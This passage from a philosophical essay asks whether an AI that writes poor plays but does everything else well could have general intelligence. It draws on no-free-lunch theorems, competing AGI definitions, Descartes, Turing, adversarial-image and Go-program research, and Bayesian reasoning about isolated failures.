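Wolpert illustrates how strange the full set of possible problems is with an example. Two scientists have the same few methods for learning from data, and both test them on held-back data. One scientist then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist's predictions are just as good as the first's. No one who asks for an AI that can reach a wide range of goals has such a set of problems in mind.

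The usual reply to critics such as Goldfeder and colleagues is therefore that AGI doesn't need to do well everywhere. *What are the no free lunch theorems* argues that AGI has to perform well in only one universe, ours, whose laws provide a lot of structure to exploit. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong calls the theorems uninteresting because we want success in most environments and don't need it in the rest. He does wonder whether a broader result might show that generalising is very hard even in the environments we care about. That would be a more serious obstacle, but nobody has proved it.

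The reply leaves open the puzzle of why a particular learning algorithm should work in our world. Wolpert warns that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to suit the structure that is actually there. A common suggestion is that today's models generalise because they favour simple patterns and the real world is full of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) questions what "simple" is relative to, and points out that we can't use past success to show that past success is a good guide. It offers a more modest guarantee, that a certain kind of universal predictor might still fail but no realistic alternative would do substantially better. People face the same puzzle whenever they learn from experience, so it gives us no special reason to deny that a machine is generally intelligent.

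Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. Someone who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book, and a general capacity, if there is such a thing, would serve many tasks in the same way.

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed general intelligence as an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he thought a system could still be general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

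The theorem is a good reason not to require that an AI do everything, but it doesn't explain why an AI would be bad at plays in particular, or give us a reason to overlook that gap. It guarantees that an AI which beats random search on some problems will do worse than random search on others, but those could all be patternless problems that nobody will ever want to solve. Plays are full of structure, and much of it, such as how people talk and what they want from each other, also turns up in tasks that the AI does well.

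### Which human?

Definitions limited to human tasks avoid both mathematical objections, but no person meets them. Nobody has mastered surgery, contract law, number theory and the violin, let alone playwriting at Shakespeare's level. Since people have general intelligence, gaps like theirs can't rule it out.

I find this argument convincing, but it applies only to abilities that most people also lack. Most adults could write a bad scene in which two brothers quarrel over a will. If an AI couldn't do even that, we couldn't excuse its failure on the grounds that few people write like Shakespeare.

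A critic can also object that people often have gaps in their abilities because they lack time. A surgeon might have made a decent lawyer but never had ten years to spare. Lack of time doesn't explain the AI's gap, since it has already mastered medicine and law. This weakens the comparison between the AI and people for ordinary professional skills. The objection seems less damaging for great plays, since many people have spent their working lives trying to write one without succeeding.

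The best defence of Kurzweil's definition is that "a human being" may refer to each person separately or to the whole species. If humanity consisted of a surgeon, a mathematician and a playwright, an AI would have to match only one of them to meet the individual standard, but all three to meet the species standard, which none of them could do. Majumdar complains that "human-level" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the people, the tasks and the resources, and AI researchers have made different choices.

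In Google DeepMind's 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg uses both standards under different names. He calls an AI "minimal AGI" if it can do every sort of mental task we would normally expect of a person. He doesn't want to set the bar much higher, because many people would then fail it. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new theories in physics, great symphonies and amazing literature. Like Legg's minimal AGI, the standard in *A Definition of AGI* is modeled on an individual, in its case a well-educated adult.

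Legg's lower standard still allows no exceptions. He would give the AI thousands of tasks for which examiners know how people typically perform, and an AI that failed any of them would not qualify. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two, perhaps longer, looking for anything that people can typically do and the AI can't, and could even inspect the AI's inner workings. Such a search is much more likely to find an isolated weakness than a random sample of tasks. So one gap can still refute a claim to minimal AGI, if it is in something people can typically do.

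Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that Legg has lowered the standard for AGI. In the post Marcus quotes, Legg requires better than typical human performance on "virtually all" of the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus says this isn't quite how the two of them had discussed AGI in public the year before. This is a reasonable complaint about a forecast, since AI will meet a lower standard sooner, but it doesn't show that the higher standard is correct.

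Hassabis prefers the higher bar. In an interview in Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he says a generally intelligent system must have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all". It must be able to devise something like general relativity and to create a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. Kantrowitz suggests that many people would call this superintelligence. Hassabis disagrees because individual humans have done these things, which shows that a human brain can do them, even if few have.

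His reason doesn't fully support his definition. General relativity, *The Marriage of Figaro* and *King Lear* came from different brains of roughly the same design, each great at different things. If we compare AI to that shared design, an AI design should pass when one copy can train as a physicist and another as a playwright, even if neither copy can do the other's job.

A stronger case for the species standard comes from claims that an AI can replace all human work, though an AI could fall short of that and still have general intelligence. A firm that wants to replace one accountant needs a system only as good as that accountant. But if a company claims its system can replace all human work, a theatre can refute the claim by pointing out that it still needs playwrights. The company can't defend itself by answering that most people can't write plays either, because its claim covers the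 work of the people who can.

The table shows how three versions of the playwriting AI do on each standard, assuming that each does everything else well.

| What the AI cannot do | Every task people can typically do | Every task any human can do |
|---|---|---|
| Write great plays, though it writes competent ones | Passes | Fails |
| Write a recognisable play at all | Probably fails | Fails |
| Write any kind of literature | Fails | Fails |

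The "probably" is there because few people have tried to write a play, so we have to guess how well most would do. The answer could also depend on why the AI can't write great plays, since "can" might mean "can already" or "can after some teaching". If the AI's makers kept every play out of its training, a fair test would let it read some first.

### Settling for most tasks

If general intelligence requires success at most tasks rather than all of them, a single gap doesn't rule it out. This definition also lets us speak of degrees of generality, which is hard to do if an AI must succeed at everything. Majumdar shows why with a simple theorem about a finite list of tasks. If we score an AI by the average it is guaranteed to reach however the tasks are weighted, its score equals its score on its worst task, because all the weight could fall on that task. An AI that scores 99 on 999 tasks and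 5 on playwriting therefore gets a 5, the same as an AI that scores 5 on everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition covering only some tasks is not really about generality. They expect some readers to call this a quibble over a word, and reply that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field. But "general" doesn't usually mean "universal". A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner sends some patients to specialists.

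If general intelligence means being able to do "most" tasks, we have to decide how many is enough. Majumdar's definition of AGI includes a breadth condition, which requires the system to succeed at a randomly drawn task with at least some stated probability. The mathematics doesn't determine what that probability should be. An AI might pass at 95 percent and fail at 99, and neither threshold is better justified as the minimum for general intelligence.

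Even with a fixed threshold, the verdict depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose we allow a failure rate of 1 percent, and the AI fails only at writing plays, which make up one task in a thousand. It passes easily, with a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the examiner replaces 2 percent of the test with extra playwriting, the AI fails about 2.1 percent of the time and no longer counts as AGI. Majumdar overstates the result by calling such changes to the test arbitrarily small, since the theorem covers only changes larger than the allowed failure rate. But the changes can still be small enough for two sensible examiners to disagree about them.

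A definition can be useful even if it draws an arbitrary line. "Tall" has no exact threshold, but we still know that some people are tall. An AI that fails at one task in ten thousand is general under almost any version of "most". The line matters more for an AI that fails at all literature, because literature might make up 1 percent of one examiner's test and 10 percent of another's.

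## What does one failure reveal about how a system works?

When a car stalls only on steep hills, a mechanic suspects the fuel supply. The AI's inability to write great plays could be a similar clue to how it works, however we define general intelligence.

### Descartes's universal instrument

In Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that a machine's failures could reveal how it worked. He thought that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one, but that two tests would always expose a machine in human form. The first test was conversation, because a machine might cry out if touched in a particular place but couldn't arrange words to answer whatever people said. The second was the range of things it could do. Such machines might do many things as well as we do, or better, but they would fail at others, which would show that they acted without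 knowledge and moved "solely from the disposition of their organs", meaning the arrangement of their parts.

The AI in the thought experiment would pass the conversation test, but its plays might give it away on range. Descartes's reasoning about range goes roughly like this:

1. Reason is a "universal instrument", which we can use on every occasion.
2. A machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each particular action.
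3. No machine could, in practice, contain enough arrangements to act in every situation as reason allows us to act.
4. So a machine will eventually fail at something that reason would have managed.

Descartes then infers from a failure that the system lacks reason. This works only if reason would have prevented the failure. That is plausible for conversation because, as he points out, even the dullest people can put words together to express their thoughts. It is much less plausible for great plays, because most people have reason but can't write a great play.

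Descartes did take care to rule out the explanation that animals don't talk only because they lack the organs for it. He argued that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but can't converse, while people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs. Anyone who wants to conclude something from the AI's failure to write great plays needs to rule out other explanations too.

His argument about success is weaker. Some animals do certain things better than we do, and a clock keeps better time than any person. He argued that if this showed they had minds, they would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. He assumed that reason improves all abilities together, so no mind could be far better than us at one thing and far worse at another.

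Turing gave a reason to doubt the second step. A digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, so engineers don't need to design a new machine for each job. He thought that complaints about machines' lack of variety were really about their lack of storage. A defender of Descartes could reply that each new program is a new arrangement of parts, and Turing agreed that someone must write a new program for each machine the computer imitates. But this reply is weaker for a language model, which answers legal and medical questions with the same program, than for a computer that runs a separate program for each job. The bad plays might help show whether the language model's program contains one general method or a vast number of special arrangements.

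### A test nobody can prepare for

Armstrong also made failure central in *General intelligence test* (2013). He suggested defining a general intelligence as a system that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment, rather than the usual definition of one that performs well in most environments. He thought the real purpose of the Turing test was to check for this, since it gives a machine many chances to say something stupid.

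The examiner must keep the test secret, because anyone who knew the questions in advance could write an algorithm to answer them. Armstrong would even let the examiner change the rules or cheat. The fewer limits on what the test might be, the stronger the evidence from a pass, since only a general intelligence could be confident of coping with anything. He also suspected that conversation might not be varied enough, because a clever program could draw on millions of examples from the internet. He would therefore test a system outside the domain it was built for. If an AI designed for language could control mechanical arms well enough to catch a ball, he would count that as huge evidence of general intelligence.

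Commenters asked whether people would pass. One wondered whether we would behave stupidly in a world where whatever has happened before is less likely to happen again. Another thought such exotic cases were unnecessary, since people already miss typos in a web page's code and ignore fact-checks during political debates. Armstrong admitted that he hadn't yet defined "stupidly" well. The definition matters for the playwriting AI because a dull play isn't necessarily a stupid one. If a character dies in the first act and reappears in the third without explanation, the author seems to have lost track of something basic.

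A commenter also objected that engineers could attach a separate ball-catching program to any AI that could already converse. Armstrong answered that this is why an AI's origin matters, since we can be sure it is generally intelligent only if it developed such skills without add-ons. The commenter thought this standard was too strict, because people seem to have dedicated modules for vision, movement and speech that our general intelligence couldn't begin to replace. If that is right, an AI could be bad at something because it lacks a module that people happen to have, even if its general ability is as good as ours.

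Armstrong conceded that his test was unfair to the AI, and said he couldn't think of one that nearly every general intelligence would pass (good sensitivity) and nearly everything else would fail (good specificity). His test is specific at the expense of sensitivity, so a pass is stronger evidence of general intelligence than a failure is of its absence.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a further reason not to read too much into a failure. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours. It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as we do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. Dogs have a more familiar intelligence than octopuses, and AI is the strangest they think we have met. They expect strange intelligence to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman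 in others, and sometimes to combine great insight with silly errors in the same domain. (They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such systems savants.)

Chilson and Schwitzgebel contrast this with a linear model, which ranks every mind on one scale from less to more intelligent. If that model were right, a mistake that no human would make could show that a system was well below our level. They instead treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others, so its intelligence has many dimensions. The same is true of people, and it would be unfair to compare our intelligence with a dolphin's by how well we perform in the sea.

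They also say that combining the dimensions into a single score requires arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system 3.56 for general intelligence, while an about equally plausible formula might give it a very different score.

In this model, a bad play directly measures only one small part of the AI's intelligence. Whether we can infer anything from it about the other parts depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think many of the correlations are weak, among humans and between species, but they don't measure them for AI.

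They conclude that a strange error doesn't, on its own, demonstrate that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. This seems right. But they also make the stronger claim that sceptics cannot justifiably use a bizarre failure at one task as *evidence* against general intelligence. A wet pavement is evidence of rain even though it doesn't demonstrate that it has rained, since someone may have washed it. A bizarre failure would be no evidence at all only if generally intelligent systems were just as likely as other systems to fail in that way.

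### Adversarial images and optical illusions

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture slightly altered to fool an image classifier. The change can be so small that people don't notice it, yet a program that correctly labelled an elephant may then confidently label it a clock. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs never learned what an elephant is. One group of researchers compared the programs to a Potemkin village, a fake front that looks convincing until someone leaves the usual route.

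Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered ordinary pictures slightly so that a standard classifier would put each one in a different category. For example, it might classify a picture of a dog as a cat, though any person would still see a dog. They then gave every picture its new, apparently wrong label and trained a fresh classifier on only these pictures. The new classifier did well on unaltered photographs, although it should have learned nothing useful about cats if the alterations had been meaningless noise. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs but that people can't see.

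The original classifier's mistake shows that it doesn't recognise animals as we do, though it may still have learned something real about them. The experiment doesn't explain every such error, since Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher has built adversarial images that don't exploit patterns of this kind.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions. People misjudge the relative lengths of two lines, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence, even though the mistake might seem ridiculous to a creature that doesn't share it.

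Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of error are related. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People's choices matched a neural network's preference a few percentage points more often than expected by chance. But an alteration that slightly influences people's choices can completely reverse a network's answer. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found even less agreement between people and networks on a range of fooling images, and agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as which images and possible answers they used.

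Another weakness in the comparison with illusions is that a person who suspects an illusion can check with a ruler. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes an AI model that repeatedly failed at a chess endgame problem. The model could have used its superhuman coding skills to check whether its positions were legal, and had already loaded the software to do so, but it didn't change its approach. The paper attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. The first wrong answer was a fairly ordinary mistake, but the failure to try something else is more worrying, because a system that sticks with a failing approach will probably get stuck in other domains too.

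The playwriting AI might show the same difference. Suppose an audience laughs during the death scene. An AI that tries to find out why, rereads the scene and cuts an irrelevant speech is behaving intelligently, even if the next draft is also poor. One that keeps resubmitting the same scene has a problem that could easily affect its work in business or medicine.

### A blind spot in a Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing them. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture,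 often just one move before.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of their games. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anybody.

The researchers also compared the network's internal activity for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. Strong differences appeared in a few channels at one layer, with nothing comparable in the earlier layers. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence, and newly trained opponents got past all of them, mostly with variations on the same trick.

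These defeats show that KataGo's way of judging whether a group of stones is safe works for most shapes but fails for rings. KataGo still plays ordinary games at a superhuman level, so the defeats don't show that its other victories were flukes. Because it is a narrow system, its blind spot can't settle anything about general intelligence. But the case does show how much work it can take to find the mechanism behind a failure. The researchers had to reproduce the failure, vary the position, and try to repair the program. A single bad stage play written by an AI gives us much less evidence about why the AI failed.

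### Looking for the cause

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability to do something, from performance on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student can know the subject and fail. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply this distinction almost only to language models' successes. These researchers are quick to suspect that a model succeeded without competence, but they seldom ask whether something unrelated to the ability caused a failure.

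They describe three sorts of cause that researchers can overlook:

- The test may demand an extra skill. Language models did worse at letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this to mean that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general, while others replied that the shuffled version required counting, which those models did badly without software tools.
- The system may not have enough room to work. The same model can fail when it must answer at once and succeed when it may write out its reasoning first.
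- Another process may interfere. A network can contain a general method for adding numbers and still get sums wrong, because memorised answers get in the way.

An AI might write poor plays despite knowing a good deal about drama. Its users might insist on a complete script in one attempt, which few human playwrights could manage either. Or its makers might have trained it to be so agreeable that even its villains are agreeable. Different instructions or different training might then reveal what it knows.

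In early 2026, someone told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four told him to walk. The car has to be at the car wash, so this looks like the kind of answer that Descartes thought would expose a machine.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigated the error by varying the car-wash question for seven models, six of which preferred walking in every version. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved all seven towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. As the distance grew, the models shifted from walking to driving much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car should have ruled out walking, but it only made driving somewhat more likely at every distance.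 The models seemed to base their answers mostly on how far people will walk, and only slightly on the need to bring the car.

That failure may not come from a shallow mechanism, because a model can get a question wrong even when it is able to answer it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the same question to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions. With a short set of instructions for structured reasoning, Sonnet gave the right answer 100 times out of 100. When those instructions were part of a much longer prompt from a commercial product, it was right between 0 and 30 percent of the time. The wrong answers under the longer prompt therefore show that Sonnet's ability to solve the problem was easy to disrupt, not that it was missing. That still matters for a system that is supposed to cope with unfamiliar situations.

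Some failures are revealing because of what else the system can do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that we can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. An AI might answer them all correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would.

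"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed to produce a suitable example 40 percent of the time. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. If an AI can explain dramatic irony but can't put any into a scene, its explanation may not reflect the understanding we would credit to a person. Most Shakespeare scholars can explain why *King Lear* is great but can't write anything as good, so the same gap in an AI wouldn't by itself show a lack of understanding.

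Finding that the AI works differently from people wouldn't settle the question either, for the reason Block gave with his Martians. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a method isn't general because people don't use it.

### How much should one failure change our minds?

A failure can be evidence of how an AI works without being proof, and a calculation with invented rates illustrates how strong that evidence might be. Suppose we think the AI is equally likely to have a general mechanism or to be a patchwork of narrow skills. Suppose also that a general mechanism fails in 5 percent of new domains and a patchwork fails in 40 percent. We assume for now that the result in one domain doesn't affect the chances in another.

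By Bayes's rule, we multiply the odds of a general mechanism against a patchwork by the ratio of each result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. A success is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, times as likely from a general mechanism, so ten successes raise even odds to about 99 to 1. A failure is eight times as likely from a patchwork (0.40/0.05), so it divides the odds by eight.

| Results so far | Odds of a general mechanism against a patchwork |
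|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 |
| Ten successes | 99 to 1 |
| Ten successes and one failure | 12 to 1 |
| Ten successes and two failures | 1.5 to 1 |
| Ten successes and three failures | 1 to 5 |

One failure cancels out the evidence from between four and five successes, so after ten successes and one failure, a general mechanism is still much more likely than a patchwork. If the AI fails in two more new domains, a patchwork becomes the more likely explanation.

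We learn very little if the AI writes competent plays and fails only to reach Shakespeare's level, because nearly everything fails at that. Suppose a general mechanism would fail 90 percent of the time and a patchwork 95 percent. After ten successes, this failure would lower the odds in favor of a general mechanism only from 99 to 1 to about 94 to 1. People who ignore this may also be judging machines against a flattering picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this habit as "anthropofabulation".

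Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that 5 percent is too low for a strange intelligence, which we should expect to have more blind spots. Suppose a general but strange mechanism fails in 20 percent of new domains. One failure then only halves the odds, but ten successes now bring the odds to just 18 to 1, and the failure reduces that to 9 to 1. Expecting a general intelligence to fail often therefore weakens the evidence from successes as well as from failures.

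The assumption that domains are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. A patchwork with one good legal component could handle contracts, leases and wills, so these may not be three separate domains. Suppose the AI's ten successes came from two clusters of tasks, and that it would succeed at either every task in a cluster or none. The ten successes would then count as only two, and the odds in favor of the general mechanism would be about 2.5 to 1. A single failure outside those clusters would make the patchwork about three times as likely as the general mechanism.

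Failures on different tasks can also share a cause. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 24 AI models' 8,573 failed attempts at visual reasoning problems by cause. The models misperceived something in the picture in 53 percent of cases and made an abstract reasoning error in only 5 percent. A model with poor perception might therefore fail at reading maps, repairing engines and judging a stage set for the same reason. On problems that at least five models got wrong, typically 80 percent of them did so for the same reason, so we may learn more about the problem than about either system from a second AI's failure.

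The AI's failures at tragedy, farce and radio drama probably have a common cause too. If we count them as three independent failures, the odds in favour of a general mechanism fall from 99 to 1 after the ten successes to about 1 to 5. If we count them as one failure, the odds fall only to 12 to 1. To choose between these figures, we would need to know which tasks depend on the same abilities in the AI, and these may not be the tasks that share abilities in people.

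## Could an AI lack playwriting and nothing else?

An AI can be bad at writing plays and good at everything else only if a great play requires something that no other task requires, or more of something than any other task does. We can judge whether that is plausible by looking at what goes into a great scene.

### What goes into one scene

Act 2, scene 2 of *Macbeth* is about 75 lines long. Macbeth has just murdered King Duncan, his guest, and comes back to his wife with blood on his hands. He is still carrying the daggers, which he was supposed to leave beside Duncan's drugged servants so that they would be blamed. He is too frightened to go back, so she returns the daggers herself. While she is away, somebody starts knocking at the castle gate.

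In the scene after Duncan's murder, Shakespeare had to keep track of two people who want different things from the same conversation. Macbeth keeps going back to the moment he tried to say "Amen" and couldn't. His wife wants him to stop talking and wash his hands. But she has already told the audience that she would have killed Duncan herself if he hadn't looked like her father, so they know she is less hard than she sounds.

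The forgotten daggers also matter to the plot. Lady Macbeth takes them back to the bedroom and comes out with blood on her own hands. She says a little water will deal with it, but in Act 5 she sleepwalks, trying to rub it off. The man at the gate is Macduff, who eventually kills Macbeth.

At the tensest moment, Macbeth and Lady Macbeth split a single line of verse into four speeches, two of them one word long. The staging is cheap and effective. The murder happens offstage, the audience can see the daggers for about thirty lines before Lady Macbeth mentions them, and one stagehand can make the knocking. Shakespeare also had to guess that the knocking would make the audience afraid for the murderer, even though they ought to want him caught.

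None of these abilities belongs only to the theatre.

| Ability | Other work that needs it |
|---|---|
| Modelling what each character knows and wants | Negotiating, counselling, questioning a witness |
| Plotting | Planning a project, building a legal case, writing a novel |
| Verse | Writing songs, translating poetry |
| Stagecraft | Directing films, designing ceremonies |
| Foreseeing an audience's response | Teaching, advertising, comedy |

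### How a missing ability would spread

Suppose the AI writes bad scenes because it loses track of what each character knows. The same weakness should make it a bad negotiator, who lets slip the client's lowest price, and a bad teacher, who explains the step a pupil already understands and skips the one that confuses her. Its novels should suffer too. An AI with this weakness isn't good at everything except plays. But if it has all the abilities in the table, we no longer know why its plays are bad. We can call this the spreading argument.

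The argument works better for some abilities than for others. An AI with no ear for verse might do nearly everything else well, but it could still write great plays in prose, as Chekhov did. A good director can make up for some weak stagecraft. Playwrights most need to understand people and construct a plot, and these are also the abilities that other work needs most.

One reply is that a playwright has to use many abilities at once, and an AI that has each of them may still be unable to combine them. But a novelist combines most of the same abilities, and so does a lawyer who has to plan a case, read a hostile witness and hold a jury's attention. The main added difficulty of a play is that everything must come across through speech and action, in real time and usually without a narrator. That is hard, but it seems a small thing for an AI to be unable to learn when it can do all the rest.

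A better reply is that the AI may not do the other tasks as we do. It might negotiate well because it has learned thousands of bargaining patterns, without having a general way to work out what the other side knows. Its success at negotiation would then not show that it could keep track of the Macbeths. This reply makes the thought experiment coherent, but it assumes that the AI has separate methods for tasks that people handle with one ability. The more tasks we explain this way, the more the AI looks like a large collection of narrow skills.

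The AI might also have every ability that playwriting takes, but not at the highest level. Writing *Macbeth* takes a much better understanding of people than closing a sale does. This is plausible, but other tasks also demand abilities at the highest level. If the AI can write great novels and settle civil wars, it already understands people extremely well. If it can write only decent novels and settle only ordinary disputes, then writing great plays is one of many things it can't do, as it is for most people.

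Some evidence suggests how a single weakness could affect all of an AI's writing but do visible harm only in literature. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared professionally written short stories with language models' continuations of them, measuring how uncertain a model was about what came next. The models' versions were consistently more predictable than the originals. The gap was larger in models with further training to follow instructions or reason than in their base models. It also appeared in other kinds of writing but was larger in fiction, where less predictable text tended to be rated higher in quality, up to a point. A lawyer using the same model might never notice the problem, because a contract loses nothing by being predictable. A novelist would notice it, so the AI would be weak at literature more broadly,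 not just at plays.

Perhaps the AI lacks only taste, so it can write a great scene but can't tell it from a good one. Then it should also be a poor editor, critic and prize judge. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found in *AGC-Bench* that language models that did better on a large set of creativity tests also agreed more with people's ratings of creative work. The correlation was 0.66 across 74 models, and some of it remained after they controlled for reasoning and knowledge. So models that are better at creative work tend to be better at judging it, but the correlation is loose enough that a model could be much better at one than the other.

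### Asking the AI to close its own gap

The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that a machine better than us at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. The same observation makes trouble for the playwriting AI:

1. The AI solves every problem except writing great plays.
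2. Building a system that writes great plays is a different problem from writing one.
3. So the AI can build such a system, and anyone who wants a great play can get one.

If the AI can't build the system, the first step is false, because the AI fails at two things. I will call this the closure argument. The same issue arose for a collection of specialists that included Drexler's service for developing new services. The argument also works if we ask the AI only for advice. If it can always say how to improve a scene, it can revise its own poor scene by following that advice, then repeat the process.

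If the AI can write and then run a playwriting program, its users will have little reason to care which program wrote the play. A human producer who commissions a great play is clearly not its playwright, but the distinction is much less clear for computers because, as Turing pointed out, one computer can imitate many other machines.

Another objection is that nobody may be able to build such a system, in which case failing to build one doesn't count as a gap in the AI's abilities. Great playwrights have existed, though, so something can produce them, and the AI could at least try to train one. But no teacher has ever been able to produce a Shakespeare on request. Producing a great playwright may depend on luck rather than skill, and then even a perfect teacher would usually fail.

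The improvement loop can also get stuck. Every small change to a dull play might make it worse, even though a completely different play would be better. An adviser who recommends only changes that help would then stop at the dull play.

The most serious difficulty is checking the results. An AI searching for a mathematical proof can discard every attempt that contains an error, so even a low success rate will do. Imagine that an AI writes a million plays and 100 turn out great by luck. Using its own judgement, it shortlists 90 of the great plays, but also 1 percent of the rest, which is about 10,000 plays. So less than 1 percent of the shortlist is great. If it wrongly shortlisted only one play in a million, nearly all the plays on the list would be great. Rereading the shortlist doesn't help if the AI makes the same mistakes again.

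Human audiences could check the plays, but slowly. At two and a half hours each, a million plays would take one person about 285 years to watch without a break. Checking is even slower for plays at Shakespeare's level, because informed judges can take generations to agree.

The closure argument therefore works well where somebody can specify success and easily check for it, but poorly for great plays. An AI could be excellent at everything checkable and still have no reliable way to write plays as good as Shakespeare's. But novels, philosophy and advice whose results take thirty years to appear are also hard to check. We might notice the gap in plays first because bored audiences show it during the performance.

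### Why literature seemed to need a whole mind

Turing quotes a passage from *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), a lecture that the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Jefferson says that no machine will equal a brain until thoughts and emotions that it has felt lead it to produce a sonnet or a concerto, and it also knows that it has done so. He then lists feelings that he thinks no mechanism could have, including grief when its valves fuse.

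Jefferson's test requires a machine to write a sonnet because of what it feels, but the sonnet doesn't have to be good. A machine that felt nothing would fail even if it wrote better than Shakespeare, and one that felt a great deal might pass with bad sonnets.

Turing replied in 1950 that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same reasoning would leave each of us unsure whether anyone else thinks, a problem we avoid through what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested giving the machine an oral examination instead. In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine says that it wouldn't scan. It agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared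 to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

These few lines of conversation involve metre, weather, vanity and Dickens, which is a good reason to think that literature needs a whole mind, since a poem can be about anything people care about. But the examination tests whether the machine can explain a sonnet, and the AI in the thought experiment, like most Shakespeare scholars, might explain great writing without being able to produce it. Turing doesn't seem to have counted an inability to write poetry against a machine. Earlier in the same paper, he imagines asking for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and being told that the speaker never could write poetry, which he offers as the kind of answer a person might give.

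AI researchers later called a task AI-complete if a machine could do it only by having the full range of human mental abilities. The name imitates NP-completeness in computer science. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and programmers can efficiently translate every other problem with quickly checked solutions into it, so that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for them all. Nobody knows how to translate tasks such as medical diagnosis into playwriting in this way, so the claim that playwriting is AI-complete is an unproven hunch.

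Even if playwriting is AI-complete, it follows only that an AI that writes great plays can do everything else. An AI that does everything else might still be unable to write them, because plays might be the last thing it learns. AI-completeness would rule out such an AI only if something it already does, such as holding an unrestricted conversation, is AI-complete at a level that includes great drama.

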